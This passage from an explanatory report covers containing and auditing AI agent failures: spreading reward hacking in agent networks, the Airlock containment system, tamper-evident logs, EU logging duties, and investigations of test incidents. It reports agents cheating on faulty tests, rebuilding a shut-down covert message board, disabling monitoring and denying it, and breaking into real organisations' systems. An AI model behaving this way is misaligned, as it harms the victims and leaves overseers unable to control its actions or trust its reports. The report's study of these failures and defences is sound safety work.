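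A trading program then began selling most of what was left in small portions spread over the day, while other controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. By the time the trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Selling gradually worked as a rate limit, whether or not anyone intended it to. A block on the total size of a group of orders would have stopped all of them, and Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013.

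### Faults that spread between agents

Knight had to stop one program, but a company with many agents may have to stop a fault that has already spread from one agent to others. Suppose the shop's stock agent wrongly writes in a shared file that the manufacturer has recalled every kettle. The refund agent reads the file and starts paying kettle refunds without asking for photos. The newsletter agent reads it and prepares an email asking 10,000 customers to send their kettles back. No agent exceeds its permissions, and shutting down the stock agent doesn't stop the other two.

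*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports experiments that measured how one kind of bad output spreads. The experiments gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents to report a task they couldn't complete and forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

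Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the 64 honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

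Every agent had its own copy of the task and could cheat using only the permissions it needed for honest work. Agents could copy a cheat just by reading their neighbours' code. Some of the cheating probably had a cause other than copying, though. In a separate experiment with no cheats to copy, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test.

Catching the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the shared record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82 per cent when it showed that the system had accepted the cheat. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to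 12 per cent after three rounds.

These rates may not apply to other models or other kinds of work, because all the networks used the same OpenAI model and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test each time. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face showed how hard it can be to stop agents from influencing one another. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests used a login they legitimately shared to turn a software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the tests and wiped the repository. According to Zhan and colleagues, newly started agents built another board within two days, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

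### Airlock

Zhan and colleagues designed a system called Airlock to stop a fault after other agents have read it, without also stopping the agents it hasn't reached. Agents don't hold logins for devices or other outside services. Each computer runs a control program that passes on every message, task and command, and can hold any of them back. In the kettle example, Airlock would work as follows:

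1. **Log what each agent reads.** The control programs record that the refund agent and the newsletter agent read the stock agent's file. Airlock joins these entries into a *provenance graph*, a record of which outputs were read by which later steps. If an agent doesn't say which inputs it used, Airlock assumes that it used everything it received.
2. **Receive an alert.** A person or a monitoring program reports that the recall notice is wrong.
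3. **Trace forward.** Airlock marks every agent that read the notice, then every agent that later read something from those agents, and so on. It doesn't mark an agent that read the file before the error appeared.
4. **Contain the fault.** Airlock can pause all the marked work and hold its outputs, which Zhan and colleagues call full quarantine. Alternatively, it can look for a cheaper set of restrictions that blocks every harmful action.

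For the less disruptive option, Airlock gives each restriction a disruption score based on how much healthy work it would interrupt. Suppose pausing the refund agent scores 40 and withdrawing only its permission to pay refunds scores 10. Pausing the newsletter agent scores 5 and holding its one email scores 1. Pausing both agents would score 45. Withdrawing the refund permission and holding the email scores 11 and still blocks both harms, and the refund agent can keep answering questions. In larger systems, Airlock finds the set of restrictions with the lowest total score using a standard method for cutting every route through a network.

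A restriction counts only if it will take effect in time. In the main tests, Airlock allowed 50 milliseconds to issue an order and 400 for it to take effect. If the email was due to leave in 300 milliseconds, Airlock wouldn't rely on being able to hold it. These times are estimates, and some orders took more than two seconds. When time is short, Airlock therefore places wide temporary holds first. It waits until every control program involved has confirmed the holds and sent its log up to that point before lifting those it doesn't need.

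Zhan and colleagues tested this on a simulated household service that controlled a real lamp. A planning agent supplied a schedule with an error. An assistant read the schedule, answered users' questions and sent commands to the lamp. A separate automation controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. An alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, and the table shows what happened next, averaged over five runs.

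| Response to the alert | Faulty lamp commands | Wrong answers to users | Commands from the unrelated automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team, including the assistant | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, cheapest set of restrictions | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

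Blocking the planner came too late because the assistant had already read the schedule. Airlock stopped all 13 faulty commands and left the automation running, but stopping the team did the same, because the fault hadn't spread beyond it. The less disruptive restrictions let the assistant keep answering, but none of its answers were correct after such a late alert.

Tracing helped more when faults crossed between teams. Stopping the faulty agent's team prevented all further faulty actions in only 15 of 54 runs of other workflows, while both versions of Airlock did so in all 54. Halting everything that might depend on the faulty agent also worked every time, but it typically preserved only 38 per cent of the healthy work, compared with 83 per cent under full quarantine and all of it under the lighter restrictions.

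Those workflows ran fixed scripts so that every method faced the same fault. In another test, language models prepared real meeting rooms from a calendar with one corrupted booking. Every model that read the booking treated it as correct, and Airlock again stopped every faulty command after the alert. The less disruptive restrictions were clearly better here, since the assistant still answered five of six questions correctly, while full quarantine left all six unanswered.

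### Where Airlock stops working

Airlock starts only after an alert. It detected 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or its time limit, but a wrong entry in a schedule violates neither limit. In most of the tests, the experimenters' software raised the alert and correctly identified the source of the fault. An alert about a later symptom is less useful. In one workflow, a faulty plan had spread to several branches, and Airlock didn't contain the fault in any of the nine runs where it started from a symptom in one branch.

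Every action must also go through the control programs, as Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of complete mediation requires. If the household assistant had its own login to the lamp, Airlock could not detect or block the assistant's commands.

Zhan and colleagues assume that faults don't adapt to Airlock, and they exclude agents that deliberately try to evade it. The agents that rebuilt their message board at OpenAI suggest that this assumption won't always hold.

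Actions taken before the alert are not undone. In the household test, seven faulty lamp commands had typically gone through before the alert, and the bad schedule stayed in the assistant's memory afterwards. For the retailer, Airlock would shorten the time between the alert and the last bad refund, but not the time it takes someone to notice the problem.

Airlock can also restrict too much, because it tracks what an agent read but not whether the agent used it. When three coding agents worked on a document together, three outdated texts led Airlock to mark 11 of the 22 messages on their shared board. With 63 agents, the central program fell far behind in reading the logs, and faulty actions occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. Still, Airlock never reported those faults as contained, and it kept its holds in place during the runs.

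All of this depends on accurate logs. Airlock relies on its control programs to record every read correctly, so an intruder who could delete one entry could hide an affected agent from the trace.

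## Keeping a reliable record of what the agent did

Three months after the shop's agent refunded £30 for the broken kettle, an accountant asks why. The payment system's ordinary log may show only that a support account sent £30 to a card at 14:02. With a complete entry, the accountant could see much more:

| Field | Entry for the kettle refund |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 18,204, at 14:02:07 |
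| Case | 9310, which began with the customer's complaint |
| Which agent | Refund agent, copy 3 |
| For whom | The shop, at the request of the customer on order 4417 |
| Permission | A token for one refund of up to £30 on order 4417, valid until 14:07 |
| Policy | Returns policy, version 12 |
| Model and instructions | The model's version number, and version 31 of the shop's instructions |
| What the agent relied on | The customer's message and one photo, which nobody checked |
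| Request | Refund £30 to the card that paid for the order |
| Decision | The gateway allowed it without asking a person |
| Outcome | The payment system sent £30 at 14:02:08 |
| Link | A code that ties this entry to entry 18,203 |

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for agents that manage cloud servers, calls for most of these fields. He and Yu point out that an ordinary log can show that an agent shut down a server, but not why the system allowed it. The agent may have misread the situation, the rules may have failed, or a person may have approved the request by mistake. Their design also logs refused requests.

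Logs can easily omit the version of the instructions an agent was given. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, attribute this to a change in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A log containing only Grok's replies would not have shown that change.

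The case number matters most when several agents share a job. In the credit-product system that Guda and colleagues describe, the tools' logs were good enough for debugging but had no case numbers. An auditor who started from a rejected applicant could not reliably find the documents and policy checks behind the decision. The company had to change and retest every tool so that each call carried the case number, and its auditors could then reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case. A shop that splits its refund agent into four could use a case number to join the four partial records.

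### Actions, reasoning and replay

The entry for the kettle is part of a log of actions. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, and a company can keep that text. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have it because it can show, for example, how a prompt injection succeeded. But it isn't evidence of what the agent did, since a model can write that it will refund £30 and then request £300.

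A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was not intentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). A company that relied on the reasoning as its record could therefore have a less complete record after changing models.

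A third kind of record holds enough information to *replay* a decision. In He and Yu's design, an auditor applies the recorded rules to the recorded facts and checks that they lead to the recorded decision. The auditor doesn't resend the refund or rerun the model, which might answer differently the second time.

He and Yu's earlier design, *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), passed a replay test on all 7,500 actions it had carried out in a simulation. However, its formula for a log entry includes a code computed from the facts the system considered, not the facts themselves. Such a code can confirm that a saved photo is the one the agent received, but nobody can recreate the photo from it. The company has to store the photo separately for as long as it wants to be able to replay the decision.

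*ESAA* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026) makes the log the master copy of the project's state for a team of agents that write software. A program works out that state by replaying every logged event from the start, then compares the result with the stored version. The stored version lists tasks and their progress, so a match doesn't confirm that the code is unchanged.

ESAA adds an estimated 200 to 500 tokens to each model call and less than a second to each event. Its log of 86 events was about 15 KB. These figures come from two small projects, a web page with nine tasks and a clinical dashboard on which four agents had finished 31 of 50 tasks. The dashboard's log was small partly because it left out some internal events, including file writes. Dos Santos Filho thinks a reader can infer these events from the sequence, but an investigator would probably want them recorded.

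He and Yu's records are much larger, with a median of 11.2 KB per request. Even so, an agent that issued 20 refunds an hour around the clock would produce only about 2 GB of records a year.

### How narrow authority helps

Even a mathematically proven audit procedure depends on all of the agent's actions going through a single recorded path. Guda and colleagues prove that their procedure marks a case as complete exactly when the case satisfies five rules, on matters such as permitted tools and current policies. But the proof assumes that agents can reach tools only through one gate. If a developer's script calls a credit bureau directly, the log has no entry for it, and the procedure may still mark the case as complete. Guda and colleagues consider this the main way their guarantee fails in practice.

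If log entries are numbered, a jump from 18,203 to 18,205 shows that one is missing. But numbering can't reveal an action that bypassed the control software, because that action never received a number. It is better to remove the ways around the software. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, only the control software holds logins that can change anything, so an agent can't change anything without going through it.

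The agent also needs its own account. If it shares the support account with three employees and a nightly script, the log doesn't record which of the five issued a refund. The accountant has to compare the refund times with staff rotas, and a dishonest employee can blame the agent. If each of the five has a separate account, the log records which account issued each refund, and the shop can shut off the agent without locking out its staff.

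Recording an agent's name isn't enough if it was working for another agent. Muruaga notes that OAuth Token Exchange, a standard for swapping one access token for another, can record a chain such as "delivery agent, for refund agent, for the shop". The standard records who delegated to whom but doesn't narrow the permissions at each step, so a company could have a complete record of the delegation even when an agent passed on far too much power.

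In Guda and colleagues' system, one agent fetched documents and others used the results to reach a credit decision. US law requires a lender to give a rejected applicant specific and accurate reasons, but the records didn't show which agent's output had determined the outcome. The company had to record the messages between agents as well as each model's answers.

A separate identity for the agent shows whose login issued a refund, but not who influenced the agent. If a customer's message contains a prompt injection, the log will correctly list the refund under the agent's identity, and the accountant will have to read the message to learn why the agent issued it.

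### Good limits with poor records, and the reverse

He and Yu simulated 10,000 requests from agents to change cloud systems, 2,400 of them unsafe, to test what happens when a system loses either its linked records or its narrow permissions. In the complete design, several independent checkers review each request. If enough approve, the system issues a short-lived login for that one action, and a single linked record covers everything from the request to the outcome. Auditors then tried to reconstruct each decision without matching up separate logs by hand.

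| System | Decisions that auditors could reconstruct |
|---|---|
| Complete design | 99.9% |
| Complete design without the linked record | 52.1% |
| Permanent login, with a rule check before each action | 58.7% |
| Permanent login and ordinary logs | 23.0% |

When He and Yu removed the linked record, the limits still worked, but auditors could reconstruct only about half the decisions because the evidence was in separate logs. When they instead removed the short-lived logins, the decisions were still recorded, but containment failed because all 300 attempts to reuse an approval for another action, another resource or a later time would have succeeded.

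The complete design had much tighter limits than the simpler system with a rule check, but without its linked record it did slightly worse. This may be because it has more parts, each with its own log that has to be matched with the others.

The 23 per cent figure for ordinary logs is less useful because He and Yu tested for information that their own design is meant to record and ordinary logs aren't. The comparison between 99.9 and 52.1 per cent is fairer because only the linked record changed. Both figures come from a simulation with known types of request. The nine decisions that auditors couldn't reconstruct under the complete design involved outside confirmations that the testers had deliberately lost.

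### Keeping the agent away from its own log

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then falsely denied it. An agent may also misreport its work by mistake, for example if it takes a failed payment for a successful one.

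ESAA's agents therefore can't write to the log or to the project. They submit a request in a fixed format, and a separate program with no language model checks the request, logs it and carries it out. In the shop, the gateway can be that program. The agent's login should not be able to edit the log, switch it off or shorten how long the shop keeps it, just as it should have no power over the backups.

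### How a hash chain works

An administrator or an intruder may still be able to edit the log. A *hash function* makes such changes easier to detect. It turns text of any length into a short code, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Muruaga's design and both of He and Yu's designs, or the stores that support them, can use SHA-256 for this purpose, which produces 32-byte hashes.

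In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here *H* is the hash function, entry *i* is the new entry, h(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous entry, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Here is a short log with made-up three-character hashes:

| *i* | Entry | h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund £30 on order 4417 | a91 |
| 2 | Refund £85 on order 4420 | 5c0 |
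| 3 | Refund £20 on order 4425 | e37 |
| 4 | Refund £95 on order 4431 | 1b8 |
| 5 | Refund £40 on order 4432 | 77d |

A thief who wants to hide part of the second refund changes £85 to £15. An auditor computes the hash of a91 and the altered entry, gets something like d24, and sees that it doesn't match 5c0. If the thief also replaces 5c0 with d24, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because e37 was computed from 5c0. Deleting entry 2, swapping it with entry 3 or inserting a new entry between them also causes a mismatch.

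A thief can delete entries 4 and 5 without being detected, because the first three entries still form a valid chain. A thief with full access to the log could also change entry 2 and recompute every later hash, since anybody can run the hash function. Muruaga's design relies on the assumption that an attacker can't get into the log store.

Publishing the latest hash exposes both tricks. Every hour, the shop could email its accountant a message such as "entry 5, 77d". If the thief later deletes the last two entries, the log will have no entry 5, and if the thief rewrites the chain, entry 5 will have a different hash. The email doesn't protect later entries, so at 20 refunds an hour, a thief could still delete up to 20 before the next email. This method also fails if the thief can edit the accountant's mailbox. Muruaga recommends combining published hashes with a store that lets software add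 entries but not change them.

Guda and colleagues' procedure can detect some missing endings in another way. It checks that every case contains a decision, so a case that has lost its last entries shows up as incomplete. But if somebody deletes a whole case, the procedure detects the deletion only when an auditor asks for that case by number.

### Proving one entry among a million

To check an old entry against the latest published hash, an auditor has to see every later entry and recompute the chain from the old entry onwards. In a log of a million refunds, this can take a million steps.

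A *Merkle tree* makes the check much shorter. The shop hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, remains. It publishes the root.

With eight entries, an auditor who has entry 3 needs three other hashes:

1. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
2. The auditor combines that result with the joint hash of entries 1 and 2.
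3. The auditor combines that result with the joint hash of entries 5 to 8, which should give the published root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) takes about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes. The shop could use such a proof to show a customer's bank the record of one refund without revealing anyone else's.

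The proof shows that the entry was in the log when the shop published the root, but not that the entry was true or that the shop logged every refund.

### No record, no action

Muruaga's gateway logs each action before it takes place and refuses the action if it can't reach the log store. He and Yu likewise treat missing evidence as a failure of authorisation. This prevents an attacker from disabling the log and then issuing unrecorded refunds through the gateway.

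Guda and colleagues log each tool call twice, once before it starts and once after it finishes, because an entry written beforehand can't include the outcome. If the system crashes in between, the log will have the first entry but not the second. The shop then knows it has to ask the bank whether the £30 went out rather than simply try again.

Writing the record takes little time. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, hashing and storing an entry took 1.2 of the 12.4 milliseconds that the design typically added to a request. The larger drawback is that the agent stops whenever the log store does. If the store works 99.9 per cent of the time, it is down for nearly nine hours a year, and at 20 refunds an hour about 175 customers have to wait. With a second, equally reliable store that fails independently of the first, both would be down at once for only about 32 seconds a year. Two stores from the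 same supplier, or behind the same login service, may well fail together more often than that.

The shop can also apply the rule only to riskier actions. During an outage, the agent could keep answering questions about delivery times but not issue refunds. He and Yu say that companies shouldn't impose the full process on routine reading or low-risk work. Their design allows different approval rules in an emergency but still requires a record.

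### A true record of a wrong input

In the worst failure of Guda and colleagues' system, the agent kept applying an outdated policy. The company's compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy document had arrived, but the person who had to sign it off hadn't done so. Applicants went through checks they no longer needed until an internal audit found the problem. The failure involved no attack and no missing entries.

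A log entry naming the old policy would have been accurate, and it would have looked correct because the old version was still the latest one anybody had approved. Guda and colleagues propose treating the arrival of a new version as a warning and sending affected cases to a person until somebody approves the new version.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* checks an agent's stated reason against separate measurements before carrying out a request. If an agent asks to shut down a server because the processor is overloaded, but the measured load is 15 per cent, the system refuses the request. In He and Yu's simulation, 175 of 2,500 unsafe requests broke no rule and failed only this check. The method needs a source of information that the agent's mistake hasn't affected.

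The shop can compare a claim of damage in transit with the courier's report. If the customer says that the kettle broke at home, the shop may have nothing to compare the claim with. The log can then record only what the customer said and that nobody verified it, so the accountant at least knows how far to trust the entry.

### Logging duties in the EU

European law will make logging compulsory for some AI systems. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to keep its logs for at least six months, as Guda and colleagues explain.

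These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as credit assessment, employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

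The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the guidelines the European Commission has yet to issue on which systems count as high-risk. A shop's refund agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, but an AI system that decided which customers could buy on credit probably would.

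Guda and colleagues found that none of the agent frameworks in their deployment produced a record detailed enough for a US lender to meet its duty to explain a rejection. A company that waits until December 2027 to add case numbers to its tools may face the same expensive retrofit.

### What the log reveals about customers

A complete log also contains customers' messages, photos and purchases. The AI Act's amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that EU data-protection law still applies to personal data that organisations handle under the Act. The shop may have to keep its logs for some purposes while deleting personal data it no longer needs.

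A hash chain makes deletion awkward, because removing a customer's name from entry 18,204 changes the entry and breaks the chain. The shop can avoid this by logging a random customer number and keeping the names in a separate table, where it can delete them without affecting the chain. A hash of the name would be a poor substitute, since anyone with a list of likely names could hash them all and look for a match.

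Guda and colleagues used a similar arrangement to keep personal data from an outside model. Their system extracted only the fields it needed from each document and replaced identifying details with tokens. The key to the tokens never left the company's systems. As a result, the model lacked the information to decide some unusual cases, which went to human reviewers.

Reasoning transcripts and browser histories can be even more sensitive. Ezell and colleagues write that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and usually leave such material out. They propose that companies keep it and give it to investigators on request.

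Keeping less data protects customers but limits what an investigator can replay. If the shop deletes the kettle photo after six months and keeps only its hash, the accountant can still confirm when the agent paid the £30 and under which policy. But nobody can look at the photo again to judge whether the kettle was broken.

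## Finding and explaining failures from the record

Noticing a failure, identifying which actions were wrong, finding the cause and deciding who is responsible are separate tasks, and a record can be good enough for one and useless for the next. Suppose the shop's refund agent spent March refunding kettles whose guarantee had run out. A bookkeeper notices that refunds are up by a third. Somebody then has to reconstruct the payments one by one from the log to find out which were wrong. The cause might be an old returns policy that a nightly script copied back into the agent's folder. The owner still has to decide whether the responsibility lies with the employee who wrote the script, the manager who never checked it, or the company that sold the shop its agent.

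### Anthropic's search of its own tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal security test. Two days later, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. In the tests it reviewed, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. By the next day, Anthropic had found, among 141,006 test runs, three incidents in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems.

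The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been on file for about three months. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

The search was also incomplete. It relied on AI agents to find the relevant runs, and they overlooked a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in a longer assessment of all four. This incident wasn't among the 141,006 runs, so reading those more carefully would not have found it. If every connection out of the tests had gone through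 one gateway, its log would have listed the runs that reached the internet.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents again, but nothing else of similar or worse severity. Even if Claude had wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to read.

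Finding all four again is weak evidence that the scan catches most incidents, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan. Even if they had been new test cases, a scan that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would find all four one time in twenty. The scan also provides little evidence about harm that doesn't involve the internet, since the first stage would have filtered out most of it.

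Anthropic could put every action in order from the transcripts, although the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and one had nearly 1,900 actions. But a transcript covers only what the agent tried and what came back, which isn't always enough to establish what happened on the systems it acted on. Anthropic first wrote that one model had got into several neighbouring systems, then corrected this to say that it had tried several and got into one. In another incident, Claude found user accounts on the victim's system that earlier intruders seemed to have created. Anthropic suspects that other AI runs created them, but checking that would take the victim's logs as well as Anthropic's.

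### An alert, a break-in and two separate investigations

OpenAI had more warning, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* covers the signs that staff saw beforehand. Willison (2026) describes the days after the break-in in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board, and others reaching the internet without permission |
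| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to the message board. The on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| Mid-July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in. OpenAI gets in touch to ask whether it is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI finds that its agents have attacked its own systems, and starts cancelling the logins they took |
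| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen Hugging Face logins and learns that it already has. OpenAI realises that the two companies are investigating the same incident |

The June alert reached the right people, who traced it to the right agents but judged that the test could go on. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. But an on-call engineer in June did not know which of that month's alerts would matter. A rule that any unapproved internet connection ends the test would have removed the need to judge whether to continue. Anthropic has since introduced live monitors that halt a test run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

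Hugging Face reconstructed its side quickly. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and in hours worked out a timeline, a list of the logins involved and which activity was only a decoy. Such work usually takes days. Their first attempt failed because the log was full of real attack commands, and the commercial models they tried refused to process it. They switched to an open-weight model on their own computers. (A company that plans to have a model read its logs after an attack should probably check beforehand that the model will do it.)

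At the end of this, Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but not which model was behind it or whose model it was. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity internally. That fits the timeline for its own systems, but the connection to Hugging Face emerged from a conversation about stolen logins that happened to appear in both companies' investigations. Giving each agent its own identity wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much, since an intruder using somebody else's login is recorded under that login.

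### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

In July, Anthropic explained its incidents mainly as an operational failure. It wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it mistakenly believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was Claude's written reasoning, in which it repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation and now says it should have avoided "such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account.

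In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site. Researchers showed each result the model had received during the run, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly described what it saw as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence, but it mostly explained it away during the task.

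Then the researchers tested whether the stated belief was driving the behaviour. They went back to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, changed what it had just seen, and re-ran it from there many times. If the model was going ahead because it thought the internet was fake, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Adding such evidence raised the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead about as often as before.

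They did the same with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's.

| Model | What the researchers added | Re-runs in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the target was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
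| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The two models had done similar things, apparently for different reasons. Opus 4.7 had written all along that the company was real, and more proof did not change what it did. It seems to have assumed it had permission. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was conclusive, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of re-runs. Nobody could have told these explanations apart just by reading the transcripts.

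Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle much either, because its answers about the same log can vary considerably with how an investigator asks. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers normally and in 27 per cent when the researchers told it the answer was a private note.

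Re-running also made the one reassuring incident less reassuring. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, and in July Anthropic took some comfort from its newest model having behaved best. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. The original transcript was accurate, but it recorded only one outcome, and an unusual one. For the same reason, one well-handled refund in the shop's log is poor evidence that the agent will handle the next one well.

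These experiments also have weaknesses. Another AI model invented some of the replies that the re-run models received, AI graders scored most of the results, and a model that starts in the middle of an attack may simply continue the pattern. Anthropic says it still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than re-runs, because researchers have more practice interpreting them. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the July mistake. The reasoning suggested an explanation and the re-runs tested it, so the two methods did separate jobs and were not rivals.

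A company can only do this if it has kept the exact version of the model and everything the model had received up to the point in question. Anthropic had all of that and its own training data, but still could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. It thinks one likely contributor was its decision to leave out some training exercises that teach models to accept failure when a task is impossible, and no log of the agent's actions would have contained that decision.

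### Naming the agent and the step

Most companies will never investigate a failure this thoroughly, and researchers have been testing whether an AI model can do a quicker investigation. The model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent that caused the failure and the step where it happened. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced *Who&When*, a set of 184 failed runs that made this a standard test. The paper reported best accuracies of 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step.

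Scores on the same runs have since risen. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried five existing methods with a newer model, and the methods found the exact step of the decisive error in 30 to 36 per cent of cases. But those runs average only 22 steps. The researchers also collected 1,140 longer runs, averaging 156 steps, in which the decisive error typically came 48 steps before the end. On these, the same five methods found the step in 3 to 13 per cent of cases. The researchers' own method found it in 24.1 per cent. On a smaller sample of 200 runs, that method reached 31.5 per cent with the best model they tried. It named the right agent in 51.1 per cent of the full set, but always blaming the agent most often at fault for each type of task would have scored 40.3 per cent.

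One of their examples shows why failures are hard to find from the record. An agent planning a trip recorded a hotel's price per night as the price for two nights. Later agents checked the budget and corrected a different mistake, but left the hotel price unchanged. By the end, the log contained several checks that the plan had apparently passed.

People find the task hard too. When two annotators worked independently on the same long run, they chose the same step 40.3 per cent of the time, and in 38.1 per cent of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Agreement is much better on shorter runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. An organisation that gives its agent short, narrow tasks should therefore get logs that people can agree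 about, although the coding runs differed from the customer-service runs in more than length.

Attributing a failure also depends on what the log contains. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21 per cent of the *Who&When* failures can't be attributed reliably, because the logs hold what each agent wrote but not what it had read. They built 220 cases with fuller records and then removed parts of those records.

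| What the investigating model could use | Right agent or component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the task and system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| All of these | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, plus the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

Inputs and the system description each helped a little, but together they helped much more. These figures all come from tests in which the investigating model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, even the version that could re-run the system found the exact step only 27.6 per cent of the time.

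### Deciding who is responsible

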